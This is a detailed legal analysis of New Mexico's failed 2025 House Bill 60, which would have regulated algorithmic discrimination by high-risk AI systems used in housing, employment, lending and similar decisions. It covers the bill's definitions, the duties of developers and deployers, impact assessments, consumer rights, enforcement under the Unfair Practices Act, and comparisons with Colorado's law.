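# New Mexico's House Bill 60, the Artificial Intelligence Act (2025)

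## What the bill was and which AI systems it covered

House Bill 60, the Artificial Intelligence Act, was a 2025 proposal in the New Mexico Legislature to curb discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance or medical care. It would have imposed duties on the companies that supply these systems and the organizations that use them. Two House committees approved the bill, but the full House did not vote on it, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025) lists it as dead from March 22, 2025, the last day of the session.

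The lead sponsor was Christine Chandler, a Democrat from Los Alamos who also chaired the House Judiciary Committee. According to NMHDCC's *Meet Our Members*, a directory of House Democrats, she is a retired attorney of the Los Alamos National Laboratory who joined the House in 2019. Representatives Andrea Romero, Debra M. Sariñana and Linda M. Trujillo also signed the bill. BillTrack50 adds Heather Berghmans, whose name is not on the text as filed. The introduced bill, the New Mexico Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), dates from January 2025. In February, Chandler's committee approved a rewrite in its place, the New Mexico Legislature's *House Judiciary Committee Substitute for House Bill 60* (2025), hereafter "the substitute". The two versions differ considerably on which systems the act would have covered.

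Chandler wanted to reduce the harm from algorithms with built-in bias and false information, according to *Anti-algorithmic discrimination bill introduced to New Mexico Legislature* in The Daily Lobo, the University of New Mexico's student newspaper. She told the paper that HB 60 was not a "message bill", meaning one introduced to make a point rather than to become law.

Chandler had worked on AI legislation before, as third sponsor of the New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 184* (2024). Sariñana was the first sponsor. That bill covered only state agencies. Each agency would have filed a yearly inventory of its AI systems, and the general services department would have assessed those systems for accuracy and bias. NM Political Report (2024) reported that the bill passed two House committees but never came to a floor vote.

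HB 60 may have grown out of HB 184, but this is an inference. Both of HB 184's sponsors also sponsored HB 60, which reused the term "consequential decision" with a new meaning. In July 2024, an interim committee heard about both HB 184 and Colorado's new AI law, the closest model for HB 60, at the same meeting. HB 184's drafter, Mark Edwards, told the committee that it had been hard to find a definition of bias that everyone accepted. The drafters had settled on results that might violate the state's Human Rights Act. HB 60's definition of discrimination similarly relies on what other law already forbids.

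### Why existing civil rights law was hard to use

A landlord who turns away a tenant because of race breaks the law whether or not the landlord uses software. Supporters of HB 60 did not dispute this. In *House Bill 60* (2025), a letter to the committee, Consumer Reports wrote that existing civil rights and consumer laws clearly apply to AI, but that cases are hard to bring in practice.

A rejected tenant first has to learn that a system scored the application, which companies often do not disclose, and then has to find out why the score was low. Christopher Moore, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the July 2024 meeting that many systems produce a recommendation that neither the person affected nor the official who receives it can explain. Software can also replace a human decision-maker whose intent a court might have examined. Consumer Reports cited a résumé-screening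 program that had identified playing high school lacrosse and being named Jared as the two best predictors of job performance. Neither is a protected ground, though both could easily correlate with race or sex, and no rejected applicant would have guessed either.

The state's Higher Education Department doubted that disclosure would be enough to expose discrimination. Hilla's *Fiscal Impact Report* (2025) for the Legislative Finance Committee describes the department's concerns that residents might still not know that discrimination had occurred, and that investigating a "black-box" model might not reveal how it had reached its result. This is a fair reason to doubt that the act would catch most discrimination. It is a weaker objection to requiring notice, because an applicant who knows that a system produced their score at least knows what to ask about.

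### What counted as algorithmic discrimination

Both texts defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that resulted from the use of an AI system and disfavored a person on a protected ground, actual or perceived. The grounds were race, color, ethnicity, national origin, religion, age, disability, gender, genetic information, reproductive health, veteran status and proficiency in English. The substitute added gender identity. Because the definition included impact, it could cover a model that disadvantaged a group even if no one intended it to. The word "unlawful" tied the definition to standards outside the act.

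The introduced bill ended its list of protected statuses with any other status protected by state or federal law. The substitute changed this catch-all to statuses protected by "the New Mexico Civil Rights Act or federal law", which is narrower on its face. Both versions excluded a company's testing of its own systems for bias, efforts to expand an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and private clubs.

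Most of the act's duties applied only to "high-risk" systems. A product was high-risk if it was an AI system, its output was a substantial factor in one of seven kinds of decision, and no exclusion covered it.

### AI systems and the seven kinds of decision

The introduced bill defined an AI system broadly as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. This might have included a lender's scorecard with point values entered manually by an employee, depending on how one interprets "infers".

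The committee narrowed this. Under its substitute, a system had to be based on machine learning, meaning statistical models that developers derive from data and that can draw inferences from new data without explicit human instruction. That excluded hand-written rules, but the committee also covered any system that its developer marketed or documented as using AI or machine learning. The hand-built scorecard would therefore count if its developer advertised it as AI. This test holds vendors to their own advertising, but it also means that two identical products can be treated differently.

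The problem of how to define AI remained after the bill failed. In December 2025, Virginia legislator Michelle Lopes Maldonado advised New Mexico's lawmakers to adopt the definition of the OECD, an organization of developed economies, according to KANW's *New Mexico lawmakers plan push for AI regulation* (2025). The introduced version of HB 60 had closely followed that definition.

A consequential decision was one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a consumer obtained employment, financial services (including lending), housing, insurance, health care, legal services or education, or on the cost or terms. An insurer that accepted everybody but used a model to set premiums was therefore still making consequential decisions. "Consumer" meant any resident of New Mexico, even one who wasn't buying anything, so it included a Santa Fe resident applying for a job but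 not a Texan applying for the same job.

The list does not include criminal justice or public benefits as such, although HB 184 had covered both. The Daily Lobo illustrated algorithmic discrimination with COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but on an ordinary reading HB 60 would not have covered that tool. A 2016 ProPublica investigation found that COMPAS produced almost twice as many false positives for Black people as for white people.

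The introduced bill's education provision caused the most trouble because it covered "education enrollment or an educational opportunity" without defining the second phrase. Bedeaux noted in *Bill Analysis* (2025), written for the Legislative Education Study Committee, that the phrase might have covered career counseling, scholarships, school budgets and even a school's strategic planning. The committee deleted the phrase. The bill might still have covered a model that ranked scholarship applicants, since a scholarship changes what enrollment costs, but probably not a career-counseling tool.

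The substitute deleted educational opportunity from the list of covered decisions. Bedeaux's second *Bill Analysis* (2025), a legislative staff analysis of the substitute dated February 25, still lists it and urges the state department of justice to define the term.

### Substantial factor

Under the introduced bill, a system's output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and was capable of "altering, advising or influencing" the outcome, even if the system did not make the decision itself. Content, scores, labels, predictions or recommendations about a consumer also qualified if somebody used them as a basis, a partial basis or a recommendation for the decision.

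The substitute covered only a decision, score, label, prediction or recommendation that somebody used as a basis or partial basis for a decision. It removed "content" from the list, and an output no longer counted merely because it could influence a decision. The introduced bill would almost certainly have covered a hiring manager's use of AI-written interview summaries, but under the substitute the employer could argue that a neutral summary is none of the five listed things. The substitute still set no minimum weight, so a score that counted for a tenth of the decision was a partial basis.

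### The exclusions

The introduced bill excluded systems intended for a "narrow procedural task", a phrase it did not define. It also excluded systems meant to detect patterns in past decisions, as long as they were not intended to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2025) objected that the definition lacked the EU AI Act's exemptions for "sufficient human review" and a "preparatory task". The objection was only partly right, because the bill did include the words about human review, but only in the exclusion for pattern detection.

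The bill also excluded 18 listed technologies from the high-risk category, including calculators, spreadsheets, firewalls and anti-fraud tools without facial recognition. A technology lost this exclusion if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. Since only systems that did so were high-risk in the first place, the list exempted no additional systems.

The committee removed the exclusions for procedural tasks and pattern detection. It kept a revised list of excluded technologies but dropped the proviso, so the listed technologies were excluded even when they were decisive. For example, a bank's fraud filter that blocks a loan application was a high-risk system under the introduced bill if it met the other tests. Under the substitute, it was excluded as anti-fraud technology, with or without facial recognition. Bedeaux does not mention this change in the February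 analysis, although it may be the largest gap in coverage that the substitute created.

Hilla treats calculators, cybersecurity and antivirus software as examples of narrow procedural tasks. The introduced bill listed them separately, under the proviso, and the substitute has no such category. Hilla's report was last updated on January 29, almost four weeks before the committee approved the substitute, so it does not cover the later text.

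Both versions also exempted systems that a federal agency had authorized under standards at least as strict as the bill's, research in support of a federal application, and federal contract work unless the system helped make employment or housing decisions. Banks and credit unions counted as compliant if their regulators imposed equivalent rules, including audits for discrimination; the substitute also required those rules to include notice to consumers. Anyone who relied on an exemption had to prove that it applied.

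### Developers, deployers and public bodies

In the introduced bill, to "deploy" an AI system meant to use it, and a deployer was any person who did so. Bedeaux pointed out in January that this could cover students and teachers, and called that probably unintended. The substitute limited "deployer" to a person or public entity that deploys or uses a high-risk system to make a consequential decision affecting a consumer in New Mexico. This excluded pupils using a homework assistant. Despite objections from several agencies, the substitute also expressly included state agencies and public schools, whose coverage under the introduced bill had depended on the meaning of "person".

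The introduced bill defined a developer as anyone who developed an AI system or intentionally and substantially modified one. The substitute covered only those who did business in New Mexico and either made a system publicly available there or modified one that was already high-risk or became high-risk as a result. A hospital that built a triage model only for its own wards would have been a developer under the introduced bill but only a deployer under the substitute. A modification counted if it was deliberate (and, in the substitute, "material") and created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Changes that resulted from a system continuing to learn after release did not count.

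### A spreadsheet, a résumé ranker and a chatbot

The substitute would not have covered a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort job applicants by years of experience, because sorting involves no machine learning and the substitute also excluded spreadsheets that do "no more than organize data" the deployer already has. The introduced bill probably would not have covered it either, because it required inference and sorting probably doesn't qualify. If the employer added a model, trained on past hires, that predicted how long each applicant would stay, the spreadsheet would do more than organize data, and both texts would have covered it once the prediction influenced a hiring decision.

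The clearest example of a covered system is a tool that learns from past hires and ranks résumés so that a recruiter can interview the top twenty. It uses machine learning, it affects an employment opportunity, and its ranking is part of the basis for choosing whom to interview, even though the recruiter makes that choice. A vendor might have argued under the introduced bill that the tool performed a "narrow procedural task," but the substitute bill removed that argument.

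The introduced bill did not make clear when a general chatbot would count as a high-risk system. Bedeaux warned in January that ChatGPT or Claude might become one as soon as one person used it for a consequential decision, which would create new duties for its developer and everyone else who used it. The bill could also be read more narrowly, so that a system is high-risk only in the particular deployment that affects such a decision.

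The substitute excluded conversational technology under certain conditions. The technology had to communicate with consumers solely in spoken or written natural language, in order to inform them, answer questions, or make referrals or recommendations. The consumer had to have explicitly accepted the deployer's use policy, and the technology could not take autonomous action without the consumer's intervention. The exclusion would cover a bank's help bot that explains mortgages to a customer who has clicked "I agree", but not if the bot could also reject the customer's application by itself. In February, Bedeaux concluded that the substitute "appears to exempt generative AI systems", which is too broad because it omits these conditions.

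Suppose a landlord pastes five rental applications into a chatbot, asks which tenant to choose, and bases the housing decision partly on its recommendation. The exclusion seems not to apply, because the applicants never communicated with the chatbot or accepted any policy. The landlord would have a weak case for claiming the exclusion as a resident, and therefore a "consumer", who accepted the chatbot company's terms. The policy had to be the deployer's, and the landlord is a deployer here and can hardly also be the consumer who accepts it. The chatbot's maker would still have been a developer under the substitute, but the committee left open whether one landlord's question was enough to make its chatbot a high-risk system.

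## What developers and deployers would have had to do

The bill would have covered a commercial tenant-screening score more clearly than a chatbot. Suppose a landlord with 12 full-time employees buys a score from a software company that built it by using machine learning on past tenants' rent records. The landlord uses it on 200 applicants a year, all New Mexico residents, and rejects one for her low score. Because the score is a partial basis for a housing decision, it is a high-risk system under both texts. The company is its developer, and the landlord is its deployer.

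Both the introduced bill and the substitute would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Their other duties were mostly about disclosing information. Developers would have had to inform deployers, such as landlords, and deployers would have had to inform consumers, such as rental applicants. The state department of justice could also have asked either of them for documents, which they would have had to supply within 90 days.

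### What the company had to tell the landlord

The company's duty of care covered risks from "intended and contracted uses" of its score. If the landlord also used the score to choose a bookkeeper, any resulting discrimination would fall outside the company's duty but not the landlord's, which had no such limit. The Electronic Transactions Association, a payments industry trade group, wanted to move more of the responsibility to users. In *ETA Concerns With HB 60* (2025), a letter to a House committee, it argued that liability should fall on whoever uses a system, partly to protect AI startups.

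The company would have had to give the landlord a summary of the score's foreseeable uses and of any uses it knew to be harmful or inappropriate. It would also have had to provide instructions for using and monitoring the score, and documentation of the score's purpose, outputs and limitations. The documentation would have had to explain how the company tested the score for performance and bias before selling it, including the metrics, how it measured them, and any independent studies. Neither text named a metric or set a passing result. A company could have met this requirement even if it reported a bad result, although selling the score anyway might have breached its duty of care.

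The documentation had to include a "high-level summary" of the training data. This summary had to cover the sources of the data, when and where the company or others had collected them, any cleaning or processing, and the factors that the system used to produce its score. It also had to give the proportion of each age, ethnic, gender and racial group in every data set.

The landlord could have used these proportions mainly as a warning. If the data included very few Native American tenants, the score might be less accurate for them. But a group can be well represented in the data and still get unfair scores, for example because past landlords were quicker to file for eviction against its members. *Agency Bill Analysis* (Curry and Thackaberry, 2025), written for the state's Health Care Authority, recommended that the breakdown cover every ground protected by state and federal law, but the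 committee kept it to the original four. A screening company probably has no data on its past tenants' religion or disabilities, and may have none on race. Neither text explains what a company should do in that case.

The company also had to supply what the landlord needed for its own impact assessment, as far as feasible. The introduced bill listed "model cards, dataset cards or previous impact assessments". Curry and Thackaberry pointed out that the bill did not define these cards, which are short documents describing a model or a collection of data. The substitute replaced the cards with the system's name and version, its intended use, its risks and limitations, and information about its training data. That information had to include "all model input data and training data", which more plausibly means a description of the tenants' records, though it could mean that the company had to hand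 over the records themselves.

Under both texts of the bill, the developer's documentation would have gone to the recipient of the system, in this case the landlord, though Curry and Thackaberry, and Bedeaux in February, describe it as going to consumers. Applicants and the general public would have seen only a statement on the developer's website summarizing its high-risk systems and how it managed the risk of discrimination.

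After a risk incident, the company would have had 90 days to notify the state department of justice and every customer it knew of. During those 90 days, the landlord would have scored about 49 more applicants. The company would have had to disclose the "known and foreseeable risks" of discrimination from the score's intended uses, but neither text expressly required it to describe the incident or estimate how many people it had affected. The department might have asked for this information on the form, which it would have designed.

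### The landlord's own duties

The landlord would have needed a risk management policy and program that set out the principles, procedures and staff it used to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination. The state department of justice would have set standards for these policies. The landlord would also have had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks, with a detailed explanation of the information it collected and used. It would have had to update this at least once a year. Neither text exempted small businesses from these duties.

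If the landlord discovered that the score had caused discrimination, it had to notify the department as soon as possible, and within 90 days at most. Neither text expressly required it to tell the screening company. This is a strange omission, because the company had to warn its other customers only if it received a credible report from a deployer or discovered the problem itself. Curry and Thackaberry noted that the bill had no criteria for detecting an incident. Unless the department passed the landlord's report on, the company could therefore have gone on selling the score, unaware of the problem.

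The most laborious duty was the impact assessment. The landlord had to complete one every year, and another within 90 days of any intentional and substantial modification of the score. It had seven parts:

1. the intended uses of the system, the context in which the deployer uses it, and its benefits;
2. any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken against them;
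3. the categories of data that go in (such as credit and eviction records) and the outputs that come out;
4. what kinds of data, if any, went into customizing it;
5. the measures of its performance and known limitations, with details of any test data, including where they came from and the share of each age, ethnic, gender and racial group;
6. transparency measures, such as telling applicants about the score;
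7. monitoring and safeguards after deployment.

The landlord could write the first, third and sixth parts from its own knowledge and the company's manual. The second and fifth would be much harder to write, because the landlord can't tell from one rejection among 200 applicants whether the score disfavors a group. The company could look for a pattern across all its customers, but neither text expressly required it to keep testing after the sale or required landlords to send it their results.

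Both texts partly allowed for this by requiring the assessment to include only what was "reasonably known by or available to the deployer". The substitute also required the landlord to state where its assessment depended on information from the developer that it could not control. The landlord could submit the developer's documentation for any part it had not modified. In *Agency Bill Analysis*, written for the Higher Education Department, Leakakos (2025) expected universities to get some of the material from developers and do some of the work themselves. A small landlord's assessment might have been largely the developer's own account of its product.

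The substitute also required deployers to make reasonable efforts to mitigate discrimination if they had cause to believe it existed. Without this addition, the assessment would have required only analysis and description.

If the company substantially modified the score on March 1, the landlord's assessment was due by May 30. The company had the same 90 days to update its website, and neither text expressly required it to notify the landlord sooner, so the landlord might not have learned of the change until the assessment was due. Colorado's current law does require developers to tell deployers about material updates, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

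An assessment that followed a modification would also have had to disclose how far the deployer's use of the system had departed from the developer's intended uses. The Electronic Transactions Association wanted this requirement deleted because it considered it too burdensome. A landlord who used one score for one purpose would have needed only a sentence or two to meet it. A payments company with many models would have had more to do, although both texts let a deployer cover a set of comparable systems in one assessment and reuse an assessment prepared under a similar law.

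The landlord would have had to keep its latest assessment, all earlier ones and the related records for at least three years after the "final deployment" of the system. If it used the score for five years, it would have had to keep the first year's assessment until at least the end of the eighth year. The bill did not define "final deployment", and the association objected that it was unclear when this occurs for a model in continuous use. It most likely occurs when the deployer stops using the model.

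Deployers would also have had to conduct a one-time review to make sure that the systems they already used were not causing algorithmic discrimination. The introduced bill set a deadline of March 1, 2027. The substitute set it at 120 days after the department adopted its rules, which would have been May 1, 2027, if the department had adopted them on its own deadline of January 1.

### Who could skip the assessment

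Some deployers were exempt from the impact assessment, and from the record-keeping and one-time review that went with it. The introduced bill exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees, and the substitute exempted those whose use of the system "impacts fewer than fifty consumers". Both added four further conditions:

- The deployer did not use its own data to train the system.
- It used the system only for the uses that the developer had disclosed.
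- It made any impact assessment that the developer had provided available to consumers.
- The system continued learning from data other than the deployer's own.

A deployer would have had to meet all of the conditions, as Bedeaux noted in February. Hilla's summary of the introduced bill is less precise and could lead readers to think a small staff was enough.

With 12 employees, the landlord was under the introduced bill's limit of 50, so it would have been exempt if it met the other conditions. The substitute almost certainly would not have exempted it, because its 200 applicants a year are four times the substitute's limit. At a steady rate, it would reach its fiftieth applicant after three months. The landlord could argue that the score had an impact only on the one person it rejected, since the substitute did not define "impacts", but this argument is weak because the score was also part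 of the basis for accepting the other 199.

The substitute did not specify a period for counting consumers either. A landlord with 20 applicants a year would reach the limit halfway through the third year unless the count restarted each January.

Basing the exemption on the number of consumers makes more sense than basing it on the number of employees if the aim is to limit harm. Under the introduced bill, an online lender with 40 employees and 100,000 borrowers could have been exempt. The substitute would have covered that lender, but it could have exempted a company with 5,000 employees that used a hiring tool on 30 candidates for a single job. It would also have covered many small businesses with little ability to assess a model.

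Read literally, the condition about continued learning denied the exemption to anyone whose system did not continue learning, even though a fixed model is easier to assess. The drafters may have meant that a system that continued learning must not learn from the deployer's data. Curry and Thackaberry asked for a definition of continued learning, but the committee left the condition as it was. The landlord would therefore have had to ask the company whether it was still retraining the score, and on whose data.

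Neither text required the developer to carry out an impact assessment. The developer had to share any earlier assessments, and an exempt landlord had to make available only what it had received. If the developer had never done one, the landlord could have used the score without anyone having assessed it.

### What the applicants would have received

The bill would have required the landlord to notify all 200 applicants before using the score. The notice would have had to describe the system, its purpose and the decision it would inform, give the landlord's contact details, and explain how to find the website notice. A standard page attached to the application form would probably have been enough. If the landlord could not reach an applicant directly, it would have had to make the notice available in a way reasonably likely to reach them.

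The landlord would also have had to tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision, how and to what degree the score had contributed, and the source and type of the data behind it. It would have had to let her correct personal data and appeal. If the explanation mentioned an eviction case from court records, and she recognized it as a case against someone else with the same name, she could have had the mistake corrected and asked the landlord to reconsider.

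This works only if the landlord knows why the score was low. If the company supplies just a number, the landlord might give "low score" as the principal reason, which would be useless to the applicant. The bill would have required developers to help deployers understand a system's outputs, which should have reduced this problem. Leakakos thought the bill might effectively rule out black-box models. Neither text banned them, but a landlord who used one would have had trouble explaining its decisions.

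An appeal had to "allow for human review" if technically feasible. Curry and Thackaberry wanted the bill to require human review rather than allow for it. The Electronic Transactions Association said human appeals were impractical for payments companies because people cannot replace software in tasks such as calculating a credit score. But a reviewer could notice that an eviction record belongs to somebody else without recalculating anything. Human review would clearly have been feasible for the landlord, because an employee could reread the application.

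The right to appeal had a more serious weakness. Neither text set a deadline for the explanation or the appeal, or required the landlord to keep the apartment vacant in the meantime, so the applicant might have won her appeal after someone else had moved in. Colorado's 2026 law gives deployers 30 days to explain the technology's role in an adverse decision and gives consumers a right to "meaningful human review".

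The introduced bill would have let deployers refuse an appeal that was "not in the best interest of the consumer", for example because a delay could endanger the person. The substitute allowed refusal only where an appeal might pose a risk to the consumer's life or safety, so a landlord could not have refused an appeal merely because it would not help the applicant.

Notices had to be in plain language, accessible to people with disabilities, and in every language that the deployer ordinarily used for contracts, sales announcements and similar information. A landlord who did business only in English could have sent an English notice to an applicant who spoke only Spanish. Curry and Thackaberry suggested adding the language of the person appealing, if the deployer had used it with them before, but the committee did not adopt this.

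The introduced bill required developers of any AI system that interacts with consumers, high-risk or not, to make sure that people knew they were dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. The substitute extended the duty to deployers and removed the exception. Under the substitute, a chatbot that answered parking questions on a landlord's website would have had to be identified as AI even if nobody could have mistaken it for a person.

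Colorado's 2026 law kept the consumer's rights to notice, correction of data and human review. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, an article by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, it dropped the duties meant to prevent discrimination in advance: the duty of care, risk management programs, impact assessments and reports to the Attorney General.

### What the company could keep secret

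Neither text required anyone to disclose trade secrets. Both defined a trade secret as information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Developers could also withhold information if other laws protected it or if disclosing it would create a security risk for them. The substitute extended the security exception to deployers.

The company would have had to list the factors behind the tenant score in its high-level summary, but it could have tried to withhold them by arguing that competitors would use the list to copy its model. The landlord would then have had less to put in its impact assessment and less to tell the rejected applicant.

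The introduced bill required anyone who withheld information to notify "a consumer" that they had done so and give a basis for it. The substitute required them to notify all affected consumers and release everything that was not legally protected. The applicants would have learned that the company was keeping the factors secret, and on what grounds, but not what the factors were. Since the company had no direct contact with the applicants, the landlord would probably have had to pass on the notice.

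It is unclear who would have checked a trade secret claim. Both texts required anyone relying on certain exemptions to prove that they applied, but that rule covered a different section of the bill and did not expressly extend to trade secrets. Curry and Thackaberry also questioned how documentation could contain a trade secret when so many people would receive it. A company might answer that its customers had signed confidentiality agreements.

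The introduced bill also let companies label parts of what they submitted to the state as "proprietary information". In *Agency Bill Analysis*, written for the state department of justice, Mendez (2025) pointed out that New Mexico's public records law protects trade secrets but does not mention proprietary information. The committee deleted the phrase.

The Electronic Transactions Association feared that even general disclosures could help criminals, who might change their behavior if they knew how much weight a model gave it. But the high-level summary only had to list the factors, not their weights, and it would have gone to customers, not the public. The state would have received impact assessments only on request, and both texts exempted them from public records requests. Information could still have leaked, but the bill would not have made public how to evade fraud filters.

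### What counted as reasonable care

Neither text defined reasonable care or set a numerical standard for it. Suppose the company's tests show that 6% of white applicants and 9% of Black applicants score below the landlord's cutoff. The company could retrain the model, warn its customers, or conclude that differences in payment history explain the gap. It could not tell from the bill which of these would be enough.

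Leakakos described reasonable care as the bill's main proactive obligation and called it "imprecise". The Electronic Transactions Association also complained that the concept of "reasonableness" was vague. Courts apply this standard in negligence cases without a numerical test, and a fixed threshold would encourage companies to adjust their models just enough to pass. But courts can usually compare a defendant's conduct with established practice, and Hilla's report noted that there was little established practice for bias testing.

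The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on which HB 60 drew, offered companies more certainty. A developer that carried out specified duties benefited from a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, though an opponent could still prove otherwise. The Electronic Transactions Association thanked New Mexico's lawmakers for including such a presumption, but the introduced bill only mentioned one in passing and never created it. The screening company could have completed all its paperwork and still had to defend its conduct without that presumption.

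Consumer Reports supported the bill but disliked the standard for the opposite reason. It would have preferred a ban on selling or using products that cause algorithmic discrimination, to make clear that discrimination is illegal however much care a company takes. Under a ban, the rejected applicant would not have had to argue about how carefully the company had tested its score, but she would still have had to show that the score discriminated. Both texts left claims under other laws intact, so she could have brought an ordinary housing discrimination case even if the company and the landlord had both taken reasonable care.

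## How the bill would have been enforced, and how it compared with Colorado's law

Under both texts, the state department of justice could have enforced the act, and consumers could have sued developers and deployers. A consumer could have asked a district court for declaratory relief (a ruling that the defendant had broken the law), an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) and attorney fees. The rejected rental applicant might have obtained an order making the landlord explain its decision or hear her appeal, but she could not have used this provision to recover the extra rent she paid elsewhere.

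Neither text expressly limited these suits to people affected by a decision. A literal reading would have let any New Mexico resident sue over a missing website notice, though a court might have required a personal stake in the case.

The bill gave the department no money for its new work. Mendez noted this in January, but thought the department would have time to request funding in its fiscal year 2027 budget. In a second fiscal report, on the substitute bill, Hilla called the expected cost "indeterminate but substantial".

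### Whether consumers could have claimed damages

Both texts also made a violation "an unfair practice" and allowed enforcement under the Unfair Practices Act, New Mexico's general consumer protection law. Mendez took this to mean that anyone who violated HB 60 would also violate the older act.

That would have given the state stronger remedies. Under the Unfair Practices Act, the Attorney General can seek injunctions, restitution and a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each willful violation, according to NMOneSource, an annotated compilation of the state's statutes. HB 60 did not specify how to count violations. If the landlord deliberately sent no notice to any of its 200 applicants in a year, and a court counted each omission separately, the maximum penalty would be $1 million.

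Under New Mexico Statutes' *Section 57-12-10* (2019), the older act also lets a person who loses money or property because of an unlawful practice recover the actual loss or $100, whichever is greater. If the violation was willful, the court can award up to three times the actual loss, or $300 if that is more.

It is unclear whether HB 60 would have let consumers claim these damages. The unfair practice clause was not limited to suits by the state, and both texts preserved any other remedy "available in law or equity". But if consumers could already get damages through the older act, they had little need for a separate right to sue for declaratory and injunctive relief alone. The substitute's official title also mentions only "injunctive or declaratory relief" for consumer suits.

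Another New Mexico law words this kind of clause more clearly than HB 60 did. New Mexico Statutes' *Section 47-15-7* (2019), on fraud by mortgage foreclosure consultants, makes a violation an unfair trade practice, separately grants actual damages, and states that the two sets of remedies are cumulative.

Consumers would also have faced objections based on the older act's definition of an unfair or deceptive trade practice. According to *New Mexico*, a chapter in a legal reference work, the act defines this as a false or misleading representation that someone knowingly makes in connection with a sale, lease, rental or loan. A landlord who skips an impact assessment makes no representation. HB 60 presumably meant to override this definition, but it used the shorter phrase "unfair practice", and a defendant could have argued that this was not enough to do so.

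Plaintiffs would also have needed standing to sue. ELFA, an equipment-leasing trade association, cites a 2005 New Mexico ruling that only buyers of goods or services can sue under the Unfair Practices Act. The rejected applicant never rented the apartment, although she might have argued that her application fee made her a buyer. A rejected job applicant usually buys nothing. A borrower charged a higher rate because of a discriminatory score would have had a better case, since she bought the loan and could calculate how much she overpaid.

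Courts have also disagreed about whether plaintiffs must prove a loss to recover money. The case notes in the New Mexico Statutes describe a 1998 ruling that allowed $100 without actual loss and a 2005 ruling that required actual damages. The clause would probably have let the state seek penalties, but consumers could not have counted on damages.

### When enforcement would have begun

Both texts would have taken effect on July 1, 2026, and given the department until January 1, 2027, to adopt rules. The substitute also required it to consult AI experts, civil rights groups, businesses, labor unions and others. The department could not have enforced the act, and consumers could not have sued, until the rules were adopted. For up to six months, companies would therefore have had duties that apparently nobody could enforce. If the department had missed its deadline, consumers would have had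 to wait longer to sue.

If the department had adopted its rules on the last permitted day, the substitute's timetable would have been:

- **July 1, 2026:** the act takes effect.
- **January 1, 2027:** the department adopts its rules, and enforcement and consumer suits can begin.
- **May 1, 2027:** deployers review the systems they already use, 120 days after the rules.
- **January 1, 2028:** the affirmative defense ends, one year after the rules.

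In the introduced bill, the affirmative defense had no end date.

The substitute contradicted itself on whether the department could enforce the act before the rules were issued. One subsection gave the department authority to enforce the act "upon the promulgation of rules", but the next set out a procedure for suing before then. The department had to send the company a notice describing the violation and how to cure it, and could sue if the company did not show within 90 days that it had done so.

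The apparent conflict between these provisions was probably a drafting mistake. The committee may have wanted a grace period and attached it to the wrong dates. The provisions could also be reconciled through the unfair practice clause, which was not tied to the rules. The department might have argued that this clause let it sue under the Unfair Practices Act from July 1, 2026, as long as it gave notice first, but the substitute did not say so explicitly.

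### The affirmative defense

The introduced bill gave companies a fairly generous defense against suits by the department. To use it, a company had to find and cure the violation through its own testing, an internal review, or feedback it had encouraged from users. It also had to comply with a risk management framework the department had designated. The bill set no deadline for the cure.

The substitute required all five of the following:

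1. The company discovered the violation through adversarial testing (feeding a system data likely to make it fail), red teaming (simulating attacks on it) or an internal review.
2. It reported the violation to the department and cured it "within seven days of the violation".
3. It complied with a designated risk management framework.
4. The deployer depended on the developer's documentation to resolve the violation, and had met the impact assessment's requirements on the risk of discrimination.
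5. The company did not intend the violation, fewer than 100 consumers were affected, and reasonable diligence would not have uncovered it.

The seven-day limit for the defense would have run from the violation, not from its discovery. A landlord who violated the act on March 1 and found the problem in an internal review on March 20 would have been too late to use the defense. An annual review would almost never have found a violation in time.

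The fourth condition required the company to be a deployer that depended on a developer's documentation. A company that only sold tenant scores could never have met it, even though the defense was expressly open to developers. A deployer that could fix the problem without the developer's documents would also have failed. The defense was therefore available only to deployers that needed another company's documents and finished within a week.

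The first and fifth conditions also conflict in most cases. If an ordinary internal review finds a violation, reasonable diligence could presumably have found it too. A company might have satisfied both by using unusually thorough testing.

A court could have tried to make the defense workable by treating the conditions as alternatives, but the bill joins them with "and". In their analysis, New Mexico Legislature staff also understood the defense to require every condition. Treating them as alternatives would have made the defense too broad, because a company could then have escaped liability for deliberate discrimination just by following a designated framework.

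Even a company that met all five conditions would have gained little from the defense. Under the Unfair Practices Act, the civil penalty applies only to willful violations. NMOneSource cites a ruling that defines willful conduct as an intentional act done with knowledge that harm may result, so an inadvertent violation would not have led to a penalty anyway. The defense would mainly have protected a company from an injunction or restitution over a problem it had already fixed.

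In both texts, the defense applied only to suits by the department. A company that found and fixed its own mistake could still have faced a consumer's suit and a claim for attorney fees.

### Exemptions for federal work and regulated industries

The exemption for federal contract work would have covered a contractor building a physics model at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but not one building a model to help choose the laboratory's employees.

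The introduced bill also exempted other systems "acquired by the federal government", so a vendor might have claimed that a single federal purchase exempted its product everywhere. The substitute closed this possible loophole by exempting a system only to the extent that the federal government used it.

Banks and credit unions could have counted as compliant under equivalent rules from the federal government or "another state", so New Mexico's own banking rules apparently would not have qualified. The substitute extended this treatment to regulated service providers.

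The substitute's heading for this part of the act mentions "insurance providers", but its text contains no exemption for them. Being regulated might not have protected an insurer from the Unfair Practices Act either, because that act exempts only conduct that a regulator expressly permits. NMOneSource describes a 2010 case in which customers accused Allstate of using software that underestimated their claims. The state's insurance superintendent had approved a general review of the company's claims handling, but the New Mexico Supreme Court refused to treat that approval as permission to use the software.

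It is less clear how the department would have enforced the act against other public bodies. Hilla noted that the Unfair Practices Act is aimed mainly at businesses and that the substitute did not specify what penalties a state agency would face.

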